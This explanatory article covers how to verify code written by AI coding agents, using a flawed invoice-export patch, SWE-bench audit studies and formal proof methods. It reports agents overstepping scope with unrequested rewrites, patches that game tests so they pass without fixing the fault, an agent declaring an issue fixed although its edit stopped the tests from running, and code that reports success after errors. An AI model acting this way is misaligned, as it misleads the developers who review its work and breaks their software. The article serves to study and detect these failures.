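# How to verify AI-generated code: checks for correctness, completeness, security, performance and scope

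## In what ways can AI-written code fail, and why does each need its own check?

Verifying AI-generated code means checking whether a program that a language model wrote does what its user asked for, and whether it does anything the user would object to. The writer is now often a coding agent, a language model that reads files, edits code and runs commands to carry out a request. Examples include Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and OpenHands. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes them as working with access to the developer's command line, files and network. The user types a request in ordinary language, and the agent searches the existing program, or codebase, for the relevant files, changes them, runs any tests it finds, and edits again if a test fails. It then submits a patch, the set of changes it proposes to the codebase, usually with a work report,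 its own account of what it did and verified.

Someone then has to decide whether to accept the patch. In *Rethinking Software Engineering for Agentic AI Systems* (2026), Alenezi argues that this verification, rather than the writing, now limits the speed of software development. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company where the volume of submitted patches grew 3.1-fold over its early-2025 level while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold. The share of patches that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%.

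Judging a patch requires a standard to compare it with. A specification is a statement of what the code must do, in ordinary language or in logic. Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, require a specification to be explicit and open to inspection, which includes a comment above a function or a line in a requirements document but excludes unwritten expectations. An oracle is whatever decides whether an observed result is acceptable, and it can be an expected value, a rule, a reference program or a person. Mughal and Bilal illustrate the idea with a function that recognises leap years. If the function returns "no" for 1900, it is right, because a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400, but the tester can tell only by getting that rule from outside the program. For most real programs, no such rule is readily available, a difficulty testers call the oracle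 problem.

### An invoice export with five flaws

Suppose a company runs a website where its business customers look up their invoices. A developer there asks a coding agent to add an endpoint that exports a customer's invoices for a chosen month as CSV, with an optional currency filter. An endpoint is an address on the site that a button or another program can call to fetch data, and CSV is a plain-text table format that any spreadsheet program can open. The agent writes the endpoint and one test, which passes.

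The code has five faults. For March, it selects invoices from midnight at the start of the 1st up to midnight at the start of the 31st, so it leaves out an invoice issued at 14:20 on the 31st. It accepts a currency but never uses it, so a caller who asks for euros also gets the dollar invoices, with no error. It checks that the caller has logged in but not that the invoices belong to the caller, so anyone with an account can download another customer's invoices by putting that customer's number in the address. It fetches the list of invoices with one database query and then sends another query for each invoice. Finally, the agent rewrote a shared function that turns stored timestamps into dates, although the export could have used the function unchanged. The statements page and the payment reminders also use that function.

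The test logs in as a customer who has three invoices, dated 10, 14 and 18 March, all in euros. It requests the March export, and the file matches the three expected rows.

That comparison is valid, but flawless code would produce the same three rows. None of the invoices falls on the 31st. Every invoice is in euros, so the filtered and unfiltered files would be identical even if the test had requested only euros. The caller owns the invoices, so a missing ownership check doesn't change the output. Three invoices require four queries, and at two milliseconds per query the delay is hard to notice, but a customer with 10,000 invoices in the month would need 10,001 queries and wait about twenty seconds. The test also doesn't open any other page that uses the date function or check which files the agent changed.

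One better-chosen invoice would not fix the test either. Moving an invoice to the afternoon of 31 March exposes the lost day but not the other four flaws. To expose the idle filter, the tester needs a second currency and a request that specifies a currency. The access hole shows up only when a second customer tries to get in, and the slowness only with thousands of invoices and a limit on the waiting time. No test of the export can catch the rewritten date function, because the fault lies in what the patch changed and the export's output can still be perfect.

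### Five definitions and their borders

A correctness failure occurs when a function the code provides gives a wrong result for an input the specification covers. A completeness failure occurs when the specification calls for a function that the code does not provide. Both definitions follow ISO/IEC 25010, the international standard for software quality, whose text appears in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Systems and Software Engineering* (2024). In the standard, correctness concerns "accurate results" and completeness concerns whether the functions cover all the specified tasks.

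The currency filter is missing rather than incorrect under a draft companion standard on measurement, ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering* (2026), although a caller who asks for euros and receives dollars does get a wrong result. The draft defines a function as missing when the product cannot perform it. The export never filters by currency, for any caller or any data, and deleting the currency setting from the code would leave every output the same. Selection by month works for the first thirty days of March and fails on the last, so it is present but incorrect. The draft scores completeness as 1 − A/B, where A is the number of missing functions and B the number specified. It scores correctness with the same formula, where A is the number of incorrect functions and B the number considered. If the request specifies three functions (export as CSV, choose a month, choose a currency),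 completeness is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67. Correctness is 0.5 because one of the two existing functions is incorrect, and the filter is left out of this score to avoid counting one omission twice.

Code has a performance failure when its results are right but, under normal load and data volumes, it uses more time, memory or other resources than its specification or users allow. It has a security failure when someone can use it to read, change or disrupt something in ways the system's owner would not permit. A slow export endpoint can cause both. A large customer may wait twenty seconds for an export, which is a performance failure, and an attacker may call the endpoint a thousand times a minute to tie up the database until nobody can log in, which is a security failure. A team therefore has to test with both realistic and hostile traffic, because passing the first test is weak evidence of passing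 the second. Speeding up the query does not prevent the attack if the attacker can still send enough requests.

A scope failure occurs when the patch, or the agent's work on it, includes an out-of-scope change, meaning an edit or action that the request neither asked for nor required. To make the new address reachable, the agent probably has to add a line to the site's list of addresses. That line is in scope even though the developer never mentioned it, because the export cannot work without it. Qu and colleagues draw the boundary at what the request explicitly or implicitly authorises. They treat overstepping it as a question of permission rather than skill, since an agent can complete its task and still do damage on the way. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, draw it at what a reasonable user would expect, which is much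 the same standard and just as hard to reduce to a rule.

Suppose the rewritten date function handles time zones differently, and the statements page begins to show some customers the wrong due date. The patch then fails on both scope and correctness, and each failure needs its own check and remedy. Testing the statements page would reveal the wrong due dates, while comparing the changes with the request would reveal the rewrite. Fixing the dates would still leave an unrequested rewrite that someone has to review.

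The quality standards have no exact counterpart to scope. The nearest is a measure in the ISO/IEC draft, the share of a product's functions that trace back to a specified requirement. But scope is a property of the change, and this measure applies to the finished product. The date function would pass because it traces back to the requirement it was originally written to meet.

### What makes a failure hard to detect

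How hard a failure is to detect depends largely on four things: whether it shows on ordinary inputs, whether an oracle (a way to tell correct behavior from incorrect) exists, whether a machine can apply that oracle, and whether the checker must know what the user intended.

A failure that occurs on ordinary inputs will eventually be found. Month-end invoices are routine, so some customer will notice a missing one and complain. The flaw that lets customers see each other's bills could remain for years, because honest customers never request someone else's bill.

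Some oracles need no specification. A crash is unacceptable in almost any program, so a tool can feed a program large amounts of random input and report every crash or hang. *Fail-Aware and Explainable Test Oracle Prediction* (2026) points out that this approach can miss silent errors. All five flaws in the invoice patch are silent on modest amounts of data.

Another easy way to get an oracle is to run the code and record its output as the expected value. Mughal and Bilal note that such an oracle catches later changes but misses a bug that is already there. If the agent had built its test by exporting March for a customer with month-end invoices and saving the file, the truncated month would have become the expected value, and the test would fail once a developer fixed the code.

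Even a good oracle may need a person to apply it, though a machine can check for the access hole by logging in as one customer, asking for another's invoices and expecting a refusal. That check doesn't need a complete specification. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) requires only a partial oracle, one that can determine whether a given test should pass or fail on a given version of the code. The same paper notes that one engineer's oracle may differ from another's. This could easily happen with the invoice request, because the word "month" doesn't specify a time zone. An invoice issued in New York at 23:30 on 31 March already belongs to April in London. A checker who needs to know which time zone applies has to ask.

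| Flaw in the invoice patch | Shows on ordinary inputs? | Does an oracle exist? | Can a machine apply it? | Must the checker know the user's intention? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last day of the month lost (correctness) | Yes, on month-end invoices | Yes, the calendar | Yes | Barely, the time zone aside |
| Currency filter never applied (completeness) | Yes, once a customer with two currencies uses it | Yes, the request | Yes, after someone turns the request into a test | Yes, but the request states it |
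| Any user can export any customer's invoices (security) | No, only when somebody tries | Usually, the company's access rules | Yes, given the rule | Little; few companies would want this |
| One query per invoice (performance) | Only for large customers | Only if someone sets a time limit | Yes, given a limit and realistic data | In part: how long is too long |
| Shared date function rewritten (scope) | No, the export looks right | Only the request, read with judgement | In part: a tool can list the changes but not settle which the task required | Yes |

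These answers suggest where checking will be hard, though how often real checks miss each failure is a matter for experiment.

### Precision and recall

Experiments on checking usually measure recall, the share of real failures that a check reports, and precision, the share of its reports that are real failures.

Suppose a reviewer reads the invoice patch and files four complaints. Two are correct: the filter does nothing, and the ownership check is missing. The other two are mistaken, one about the separator in the CSV file and one about handling an empty value where the value cannot be empty. The patch contains five failures, so the reviewer's recall is 2/5, or 40%, and precision is 2/4, or 50%. The agent's own test reported no failures, so its recall is zero and its precision is undefined, because there are no reports to divide by.

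It is easy to raise either precision or recall if the other is allowed to fall. A check that rejects every patch has perfect recall but is useless. One that flags only crashes on start-up will rarely be wrong, but it will miss nearly every failure. Measuring either one also requires an oracle to establish which failures are real. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* counts a failing test as a true positive only if the oracle determines that it should fail.

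Precision also depends on how common the failure is. Suppose a check finds 90% of access holes and wrongly flags 5% of sound patches. If 200 of 1,000 patches have a hole, it reports 180 real holes and 40 false ones, a precision of 82%. If only 10 of the 1,000 have a hole, it reports 9 real holes and about 50 false ones, a precision of roughly 15%. A precision figure from an experiment in which half the samples were faulty therefore does not carry over to a codebase where faults are rare. A precision of 15% may still be acceptable for access holes, where a single miss can expose every customer's bills, but it may be far too low for complaints about speed.

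## How much does a passing test suite show about correct behaviour?

A test suite is a collection of tests run together, and it passes when every test passes. A pass shows that the code gave acceptable results on the tested inputs, as judged by the tests' oracles. The code may still fail on other inputs, and an oracle may accept a wrong result or reject a right one. Researchers have measured these problems in patches from coding agents and found that none of them is rare.

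### Testing techniques and their oracles

The agent's test of the invoice export is an example-based test, in which the author picks an input and writes down the expected result. Regression tests and hidden tests usually take the same form. A project reruns its regression tests after each change to check whether anything that used to work has broken. The agent cannot see hidden tests while it works, so it cannot adjust the code to fit them. Other techniques choose inputs or judge outputs differently.

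| Technique | What the tester does | Oracle | Does it expose the export's lost last day? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example-based test | Runs the code on a chosen input | An expected result that someone wrote down | Only if someone chooses an invoice from the last day |
| Regression test | Reruns older tests after a change | The project's earlier behaviour | No, because the export is new |
| Hidden test | Runs a test that the agent could not see | An expected result from outside the agent's view | Only if its author thought of month-end |
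| Differential test | Runs two programs on the same inputs | The other program's output | Yes, if an input falls on the last day and the other program is right |
| Property-based test | Generates many random inputs | A rule that every result must obey | Very probably, given enough invoices |
| Fault injection | Makes something the code depends on fail | A rule about how the code should respond | No, because the bug appears when everything works |
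| Mutation testing | Inserts small bugs and reruns the tests | The existing tests, which ought to fail | Indirectly, by showing that no test covers month-end |

Differential testing spares the tester from working out expected results. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes it as running the candidate and a trusted reference on the same inputs and comparing the results. For instance, if the company's accounting system already lists invoices by month, a tester could compare that list with the export for every customer. An invoice from 31 March would appear in the list but not in the export. The comparison won't reveal a bug that both programs share, and when their results differ, someone still has to find out which is right.

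Property-based testing checks the code against a rule, so it needs no second program. The tester writes the rule, and a tool tries random inputs to find any that break it. One rule for the export is that the twelve monthly files for a year must together contain every invoice of that year exactly once. The lost day breaks this rule because an invoice from 31 March appears in no file. However, an export that swapped the March and April invoices would obey it, so a tester usually needs several rules.

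Mutation testing measures how well a test suite detects bugs. A tool makes many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small artificial bug, and runs the suite on every copy. If a test fails, the suite has "killed" that mutant. The mutation score is the number of killed mutants divided by the total, excluding any that behave identically to the original program.

Suppose a tool makes five mutants of the export. The agent's test kills the one that returns an empty file and the one that leaves out the amounts, for a score of 2/5, or 40%. The other three survive. One starts the month on the 2nd. Another ignores the month entirely, and the test misses this because its customer has invoices only in March. The last ends the month one day later, which is the correct code, so the test passes with or without the bug. A developer who asked why that mutant survived would find that the original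 export omits the last day of the month.

*Probe to Generate* (2026) applies the same idea to real projects. Its tool makes small edits inside developers' fixes and keeps those that change the program's behaviour but still pass all the original tests. In one example from Django, a framework for building websites, the tests checked the output of a text-escaping function but never ran the URL-processing code that depends on it.

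### What a run of passes says about the failure rate

In a thirty-day month such as April, the same fault loses every invoice dated the 30th. If a tester picks invoice dates at random from that month, a test with one invoice has a 29 in 30 chance of missing the fault. The chance that every test misses it is (29/30)^3, or about 90%, for three tests and about 3.4% for a hundred. The tester needs 89 tests for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

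When every test has passed, the tester still wants to know how often the code could fail. If it fails on a share p of inputs, the probability that n random tests all pass is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, code with a failure rate above 3/n would pass all n tests less than 5% of the time. So n passes put the failure rate below about 3/n with 95% confidence. A hundred passes give a bound of 3%, and getting the bound down to one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 passes. Three passes tell the tester very little, because the exact calculation allows a failure rate of up to 63%.

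The rule assumes that the tester draws each input independently from the same mix of inputs that the code will receive in use. Real invoices may not be spread evenly over the month. If a fifth of them carry the last day's date, the export loses 20% of real invoices, but a tester who picks every day with equal probability triggers the fault in only 3.3% of tests. The rule also assumes that the oracle detects every failure. It does not apply to the agent's three invoices, because the agent chose their dates.

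One well-chosen date exposes this bug, so random inputs are more useful for faults that nobody suspects. They are much more likely to find a fault when each one contains many cases. QuickCheck and Hypothesis, two popular property-based testing tools, try 100 inputs by default. If each input were a customer with ten randomly dated invoices, the suite would check 1,000 dates, and the chance of missing the lost day would be negligible.

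The calculation also breaks down if the agent sees which tests fail and edits the code until they pass. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, tested this on 449 tasks with two older models. Of the first patches that passed a set of generated tests, 22% from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 33% from GPT-4o failed the hidden tests. After the models revised their patches using the results of the generated tests, these shares rose to about 25% and 36%, so passing the generated tests had become weaker evidence that a patch was correct. The revision still helped slightly, as the number of patches that passed both sets of tests rose from 179 to 187 for Claude and from 118 to 127 for GPT-4o.

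### Passing patches that behave wrongly

Most of the evidence on this comes from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real issues from open-source Python projects. An agent receives the text of an issue and a copy of the project from before the fix, then submits a patch. The benchmark runs hidden tests from the developers' own fix, which serves as the reference solution. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that human developers screened for quality.

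*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) examined 877 patches that three agents had written and that had passed SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark runs only the test files that the developers changed in their fix, so the researchers first made a simple extra check by running every test in each project. On average, 7.8% of the patches failed a test that the developers' fix passed.

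They then built PatchDiff, a differential testing tool. It finds functions that lead to the changed code, shows them to a language model along with both patches, and asks for a test that passes on one patch and fails on the other. It runs each test 20 times on each version and discards tests whose outcome varies by chance. PatchDiff found a difference in behaviour for 29.6% of the patches, most of which had passed the developers' full suite.

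One of the differences came from SymPy, a Python library for algebra. With automatic evaluation switched off, SymPy wrongly rejected ordinary points as having imaginary coordinates. The developers corrected the check. An agent's patch instead skipped the check whenever evaluation was off, so ordinary points worked again and the tests passed. PatchDiff's test created a point that did have an imaginary coordinate. The developers' version correctly raised an error, but the agent's version accepted the point.

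A patch can differ from the reference and still be correct, because an issue may allow more than one behaviour. Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of the 260 differing patches by hand. They judged 22 wrong and 4 correct but could not decide on the other 51, so between 29% and 95% of the sample could be wrong. Counting only the certain cases, they estimate that about 11% of all passing patches are wrong and that the agents' scores are about six percentage points too high.

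*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used mutation testing to strengthen the benchmark. A language model wrote plausible but wrong versions of the reference fix that passed the existing tests, then wrote new tests to reject them. The stronger suites rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of 11,041 previously passing patches from 30 leading agents, and the top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. In one Django task, the old test tried only a text password, and 25 patches that passed it failed when the password was a number.

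Their results also show why running every line of a patch is not enough. A test can run a faulty line without checking the value it produces. The model's first tests caught at least one faulty patch in 190 of the 500 tasks. Further tests aimed at lines that had not yet run raised this only to 198, while tests aimed at the wrong versions raised it to 251.

The most recent of these audits, *TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), covers much newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6. An auditing agent listed the requirements in each task's text and wrote tests for any that a patch seemed to violate. A test counted only if the reference passed it and a second agent confirmed, from the task's text alone, that the behaviour was required. The second condition keeps patches from being rejected merely because they differ from the reference. The audit rejected 1,545 of 4,487 passing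 patches, or 34.4%.

The rate varied widely between benchmarks. The audit rejected 7.6% of passing patches on SWE-bench Verified and 29.2% on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set that covers several programming languages. It rejected 43.5% on DeepSWE, a set of long tasks with tests written by hand to avoid weak ones. DeepSWE accounted for 1,240 of the 1,545 rejected patches.

The auditor, itself a language model (GPT-5.5), may also be unreliable. Yao and colleagues tried a cheaper method that mostly reuses tests from one patch's audit on other patches for the same task. On three benchmarks, it rejected 1,863 patches. The full audit had rejected 1,265 and matched only 49% of the cheaper method's rejections. The researchers attribute the disagreement mainly to vague task descriptions, but most of those rejections rest on tests that the second agent had approved. Either the full audit missed hundreds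 of faulty patches, or the second agent approved tests that the task descriptions don't support, so the 34.4% could be too low or too high.

Across the three studies, the share of wrong patches on SWE-bench Verified ranges from about 8% to 20%. These figures don't form a trend, because the agents, the patches and the rules for rejecting a patch all differ. Each figure could also be too low. *Decided or Open?* (2026) points out that such tests can show that a patch is wrong but not that it is correct, so a leaderboard that counts every patch not shown to be wrong as solved reports the best case.

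All three studies relied on a reference fix. A developer who has just asked for a new invoice export doesn't have one and has to use an older program that does something similar, general rules, or the tests that came with the patch.

### Tests that reject correct code

A suite can also fail code that works. Suppose the developer asked for the export without naming any columns, and the agent headed one "Date". A hidden test that checks for a column headed "Invoice date" would fail, although the export did what the developer asked.

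OpenAI found many tests of this kind when it audited SWE-bench Verified. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company reviewed 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because its model o3 did not solve them consistently. At least 59.4% had material flaws in their tests or descriptions, including tests that rejected working solutions. Wu and colleagues note that at least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, but that tasks chosen because a model struggles with them are not a representative sample of the benchmark. Even if the other 362 tasks had no flaws, the flawed ones, at least 82, would make up at least 16% of the benchmark.

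OpenAI also reports that the benchmark is contaminated, meaning that its problems or solutions appeared in models' training data. A model that has memorised the developers' fix will tend to write code that behaves like it, which may be one reason Yao and colleagues rejected so few patches on this benchmark.

OpenAI initially recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement but later audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, some tasks are too strict and others too vague or misleading, and OpenAI has withdrawn its endorsement. The 30% is a share of tasks, so it does not measure how many correct patches the tests rejected.

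Weak tests raise an agent's score on SWE-bench Pro and overly narrow tests lower it, and there is no reason to expect the two effects to cancel out. Comparing two agents is also risky, because one may be better at guessing the names and messages that the tests expect.

Stronger tests can reject correct code more often. Yu and colleagues found that in 53 of the 500 tasks, some of the tests they had generated required details specific to the developers' own fix, and they revised or removed those tests. The 19.8% rejection rate comes from the corrected suites. Excluding those 53 tasks lowers it to 15.2%, so most of the result does not depend on the corrections.

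A good test suite has to accept every correct patch and reject every wrong one, and few generated suites do both. In *SWEPatchTest* (2026), Wu and colleagues evaluate generated tests on 619 tasks, with an average of about 45 correct and 89 incorrect patches per task. Their best set-up produced tests that failed on the original code and passed on the reference solution for 59% of the tasks, but it classified all the sampled patches correctly for only 9%. The correctness labels come from the benchmark's own tests, so some are probably wrong.

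Wu and colleagues describe another experiment, in which researchers used generated tests to filter patches. About 48% of the patches that passed the filter were correct by the benchmark's standard, but the filter rejected 80% of all the correct patches. A team that discards every patch that fails a generated test may lose more correct patches than it expects.

Human judgement doesn't fully resolve these disputes. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which 35 professional developers assessed 189 patches. Each patch received five judgements, which were unanimous for only 118 patches. In a separate set of 257 patches that researchers had labelled correct, generated tests flagged 16 as incorrect. Inspection showed that ten of the 16 had been mislabelled and the other six were false alarms.

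### The Django flush repair

Even a test that runs the broken operation can pass if it checks for an event that another operation also produces. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) traces one such case in Django.

Programs often hold their output in memory and send it in batches. Flushing the output sends it immediately. Django's command-line tools write through a wrapper around the real output stream, and flushing the wrapper did not flush the stream. A message such as "Working..." could therefore fail to appear while a long job ran.

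The developers' test replaced the real stream with a stand-in that records every call. The test wrote "Working...", flushed the wrapper, wrote "OK", and then checked that the stand-in had been flushed at some point. The original code never flushed the stand-in, so the test failed, as it should.

A small model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, left the wrapper's flush operation broken and added a flush to its write operation instead. The test passed, but when Gao traced the calls, both flushes the stand-in had received came from the writes rather than from the line that was supposed to cause one. Clearing the record of calls just before that line made the test fail. The patch also caused an error with output objects that support writing but not flushing, which had worked before. Another small model, Devstral Small 2, repaired the flush operation itself and passed both versions of the test.

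The test could even pass without the call it was meant to check. Gao deleted the flush line from the test and ran it on the developers' own fix, and it still passed. This is probably because Python flushes a stream of this type when discarding it, and the stand-in recorded that flush too.

This evidence comes from one issue and one faulty patch, which the same model produced twice, so it shows that such a pass can happen but not how often. The fix adds one line to the test, which should clear the record immediately before the operation and check it immediately after.

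The tools that run the tests can produce false results too. Wu and colleagues report that one set-up in early research on automatic program repair used the patched PHP interpreter to help decide whether its own tests passed. When later researchers corrected the program that reads SWE-bench's test logs, that change alone altered the verdict on 79 patches in SWE-bench Verified. In another of Gao's cases, an agent's edit broke a function that Django's test runner needs in order to start, so neither of the two requested test suites ran, but the agent declared the issue fixed.

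### Code that reports success after an error

When an operation fails, most programming languages raise an exception, a signal that stops the program unless some code catches it. Code can catch an exception and carry on as if the operation had worked. *AIRA* (Parris, 2026) gives the example of a function that saves data and returns the status "ok". If the save fails, the function logs a warning and returns "ok" anyway. A test with a working database passes, but when a save fails, the calling code gets no indication that the data was lost.

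Parris claims that AI-written code does this more often than human code. To test this, he built a static analysis tool (one that examines source code without running it) with 15 checks for such patterns, two of which need a person. He compared 955 files attributed to AI with 955 human-written files, matched by language and size. The AI files had 0.435 serious findings per file, 1.8 times the 0.242 in the human files. The AI files had the higher rate in JavaScript, Python and TypeScript alike.

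The details support a narrower claim. The largest gap was in exception handling, where the tool flagged 263 failures in the AI files and 185 in the human files, a ratio of about 1.4. The human files did worse on unsupervised background tasks, and three other checks were nearly even. The published breakdown gives no counts for the check that best matches the example, which looks for code that returns success after a failure.

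The result may also depend on which files were sampled. An earlier pilot with 300 human files and 300 agent files found no difference in Python, and in TypeScript the human files looked worse. One file accounted for 22 of the 32 serious findings in the human TypeScript files. Parris improved the sampling for the larger study but did not match files by type of program, so agents may have been given more of the work that calls for catching errors. The tool also counts patterns, some of which he acknowledges are intentional.

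This is moderate evidence, from one researcher using his own tool, that AI-written files contain more suspicious exception handling. Parris's explanation is that human raters penalise a crash more than a quietly wrong answer, so training on their ratings favours code that hides errors. The data don't test this explanation, and he lists comparing models before and after such training as future work.

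Fault injection can expose this behaviour regardless of who wrote the code. For the function that saves data, the tester replaces the real save operation with one that always raises an exception, then calls the function. The oracle is the rule that the function must not return "ok" when nothing was saved. A correct version passes the exception to its caller, while the faulty version returns "ok" and fails the test. The tester should also try a save that returns a failure value without raising an exception, because the example function ignores that value too.

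The same approach works for the invoice export. A tester can cut the database connection halfway through a request and check that the customer gets an error message rather than a shortened file that looks complete. Each test covers one failure at one moment, so the tester has to choose which failures to try. Someone also has to decide what the right response is. For example, a site that loses its cache (a store of recent results that speeds it up) should usually keep working without it, and a test that required an error in that case would reject good code.

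Teams should inject faults into their checking tools as well. Gao did this by removing npm, which a helper script needed to run a project's tests. The script could still report "all tests clean", although no test had run. A team can check its own set-up for this problem by adding a test that must fail and seeing whether anyone is notified.

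## What can formal proof establish that tests cannot?

Formal verification uses logic to check that a program meets a specification on every input the specification covers, while tests check only the inputs that a tester tries. The specification has to be a precise logical statement. The result applies only to that statement and depends on the tool's assumptions about everything outside the program.

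### Bounded model checking

In bounded model checking, the developer writes a property that must always hold, such as "the export contains every invoice dated in March". The developer also sets a limit on how many times each loop may repeat. The tool then works in four steps:

1. It replaces each loop with copies of its body. With a limit of three, a loop over the invoices becomes three blocks of code, one per invoice.
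2. It translates the result into a logical formula whose variables stand for the inputs and intermediate values.
3. It adds the condition that the property is false.
4. It gives the formula to a solver, a program that looks for values that make a formula true.

If the solver finds such values, they are a counterexample, a concrete input that breaks the property. For the invoice export, it would find an invoice from the 31st, such as the one issued at 14:20. If the solver shows that no such values exist, no input within the limit can break the property. Three March invoices, timed to the minute, can have about 89 trillion combinations of times (44,640^3). No test suite could run them all, but the solver analyzes large groups of them at once.

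The guarantee covers only runs that stay within the loop limit. If the export dropped every row after the thousandth, a check limited to three invoices would still pass. Many tools can also check whether any run can exceed the limit. If none can, the guarantee covers every run. Otherwise the developer can raise the limit, but the formula grows with it and the solver may run out of time or memory.

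The guarantee also depends on how the developer models the program's environment. A formula can't practically include a whole database server, so the developer substitutes a short description of what a query may return. If the description assumes that every query succeeds, the proof doesn't cover how the program behaves when the connection is lost.

### Deductive verification

Deductive verification has no loop limit but requires more work from the author, who must write a contract for each function. The precondition is what must be true when the function starts, and the postcondition is what the function guarantees when it finishes. Logicians write this as {P} C {Q}, which means that if P is true before code C runs, and C finishes, then Q is true afterwards.

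Take the part of the export that selects invoices. Its precondition could be that every invoice has a valid timestamp, and its postcondition that the output contains exactly the March invoices. The code goes through a list of n invoices and copies the ones it selects. To prove the postcondition for a list of any length, the author supplies a loop invariant, a statement that stays true after every step. Here it is "the output contains exactly the March invoices among the first i". The verifier checks three things:

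- **Start:** when i is 0, the code has examined nothing and the output is empty, so the invariant is true.
- **Step:** if the invariant is true for the first i invoices, it is still true after the code handles the next one.
- **End:** when i reaches n, the invariant implies the postcondition.

This is proof by induction, so it covers any number of invoices. The agent's code fails the second check because the next invoice could be from the afternoon of 31 March, and the code would skip it. The author must also show that the loop ends, usually by naming a quantity that shrinks at each step, such as n − i.

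Dafny, a programming language designed for verification, and Verus, a verifier for Rust, turn these checks into formulas for a solver. If the solver can't complete a proof, the author adds intermediate facts as hints. In Lean, a proof assistant, the author usually writes more of the proof, and a small trusted program checks every step. A proof can fail even when the code is correct, because the invariant is too weak or the solver ran out of time.

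A successful proof establishes that the code meets its contract. It still relies on the verifier, on any contract the author has assumed for outside code such as the database, and usually on the compiler. *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a contract with an impossible precondition accepts every program, because no input satisfies the precondition.

### How a sorting function can cheat

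Suppose the postcondition for a sorting function requires only that the output is in ascending order. A verifier would correctly accept a function that ignores its input and returns an empty list, because an empty list has no two elements in the wrong order.

Some obvious fixes still allow wrong outputs. If the output must also have the same length as the input, the function can return [0, 0, 0] for [3, 1, 3]. If the output must also contain the same set of values, the function can still return [1, 1, 3].

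The contract should require the output to be a permutation of the input, meaning that every value occurs equally often in both. The empty list then fails because the input contains two 3s and the output contains none, and [1, 1, 3] fails because it contains just one. Only [1, 3, 3] passes. Any list of numbers has exactly one permutation in ascending order, since the smallest number must come first, the next smallest second, and so on. The contract therefore allows only one output for each input.

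The contract still doesn't limit the running time. A function could meet the contract by trying one ordering after another until it found the right one, which could take about 2.4 quintillion attempts for 20 different numbers.

Models write contracts with similar gaps. In an example from *VerusEval*, a function should return a shortest list from a collection of lists. The generated contract requires the result to have the minimum length but doesn't require it to come from the collection, so for the lists [1, 2] and [3] it allows [9]. *Spec-Harness* (2026) describes a function that swaps the case of a letter and returns any other character unchanged. The model's postcondition covers only lower-case letters and allows any capital as the result, so "a" could become "Q". Its precondition also excludes valid inputs such as "+". The verifier accepted both the code and this contract.

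### Proving a given specification

Several benchmarks give a model a formal specification and ask for code with a proof that a machine can check. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models this way. Together, the models solved 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean, counting a task as solved if any model succeeded. The best single model in each language solved 67.5%, 30.9% and 17.9% respectively. On most tasks, models had up to five attempts and saw error messages between them.

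Newer systems score much higher than earlier ones on *VERINA* (2025), a set of 189 Lean tasks. The best single model in the 2025 study solved 15.3%. *P³* (2026) reports 59.3% for Gemini 3 Pro, and 72.0% when the model planned the program and the proof together. Some of the gain may come from better access to Lean's tools.

*CLEVER* (2025) also tests whether a model can write the specification. The model reads a description in English, writes a formal specification, and proves it equivalent to a hidden reference. It then writes code and proves that the code meets the reference. In the original evaluation, no system completed more than one of the 161 tasks. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026), Sosso, Arora and Spitters report 59 completed tasks with Claude Opus 4.6, using newer tools and different time limits.

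They also found errors in 80 of the 161 reference specifications, and CLEVER's authors accepted every finding. In 15 cases the reference used "and" where it needed "if". For example, "if the list is not empty, the result is its largest element" becomes "the list is not empty and the result is its largest element", which no program can satisfy for an empty list.

On the 78 tasks without such defects, GPT-5.4 wrote and proved code for 72 and Claude for 70. The best agents now usually succeed on short functions with a sound specification. But Claude also proved code correct against 34 of the flawed reference specifications, so a finished proof is poor evidence that the specification was right.

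Proof remains difficult for harder problems and larger programs. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) cites the original results for VeriContest, a set of 946 programming-contest problems. Given the specification and working Rust code, GPT-5.5 completed the Verus proof for only 13.95% of them.

*Vero* (Ye, Lou et al., 2026) tested agents on 43 multi-module projects with 2,705 specifications in total. The best agent wrote the code and proved every specification in 27 projects, while no agent managed this in ten of them. The agents tended to prove each specification separately instead of proving intermediate results they could reuse. They sometimes succeeded by replacing an algorithm that was hard to verify with a simpler one. The simpler algorithm could be much slower and still satisfy a specification that doesn't cover speed.

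Scores on real projects can also depend on how much of the proof people have already written. *SeVerus* (2026) notes that the best agent solved over 80% of 849 proof tasks from eight Verus projects, with much of the supporting proof material still in place. When *SeVerus* removed that material, all three models it tested succeeded less often and cost more.

### Writing the right specification

*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) measured specification writing separately from proof. Models were given 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming-contest site, and wrote only a precondition and a postcondition for each. Each specification had to accept valid inputs and correct outputs and reject invalid inputs and wrong outputs. Many of the test cases came from competitors trying to break each other's programs.

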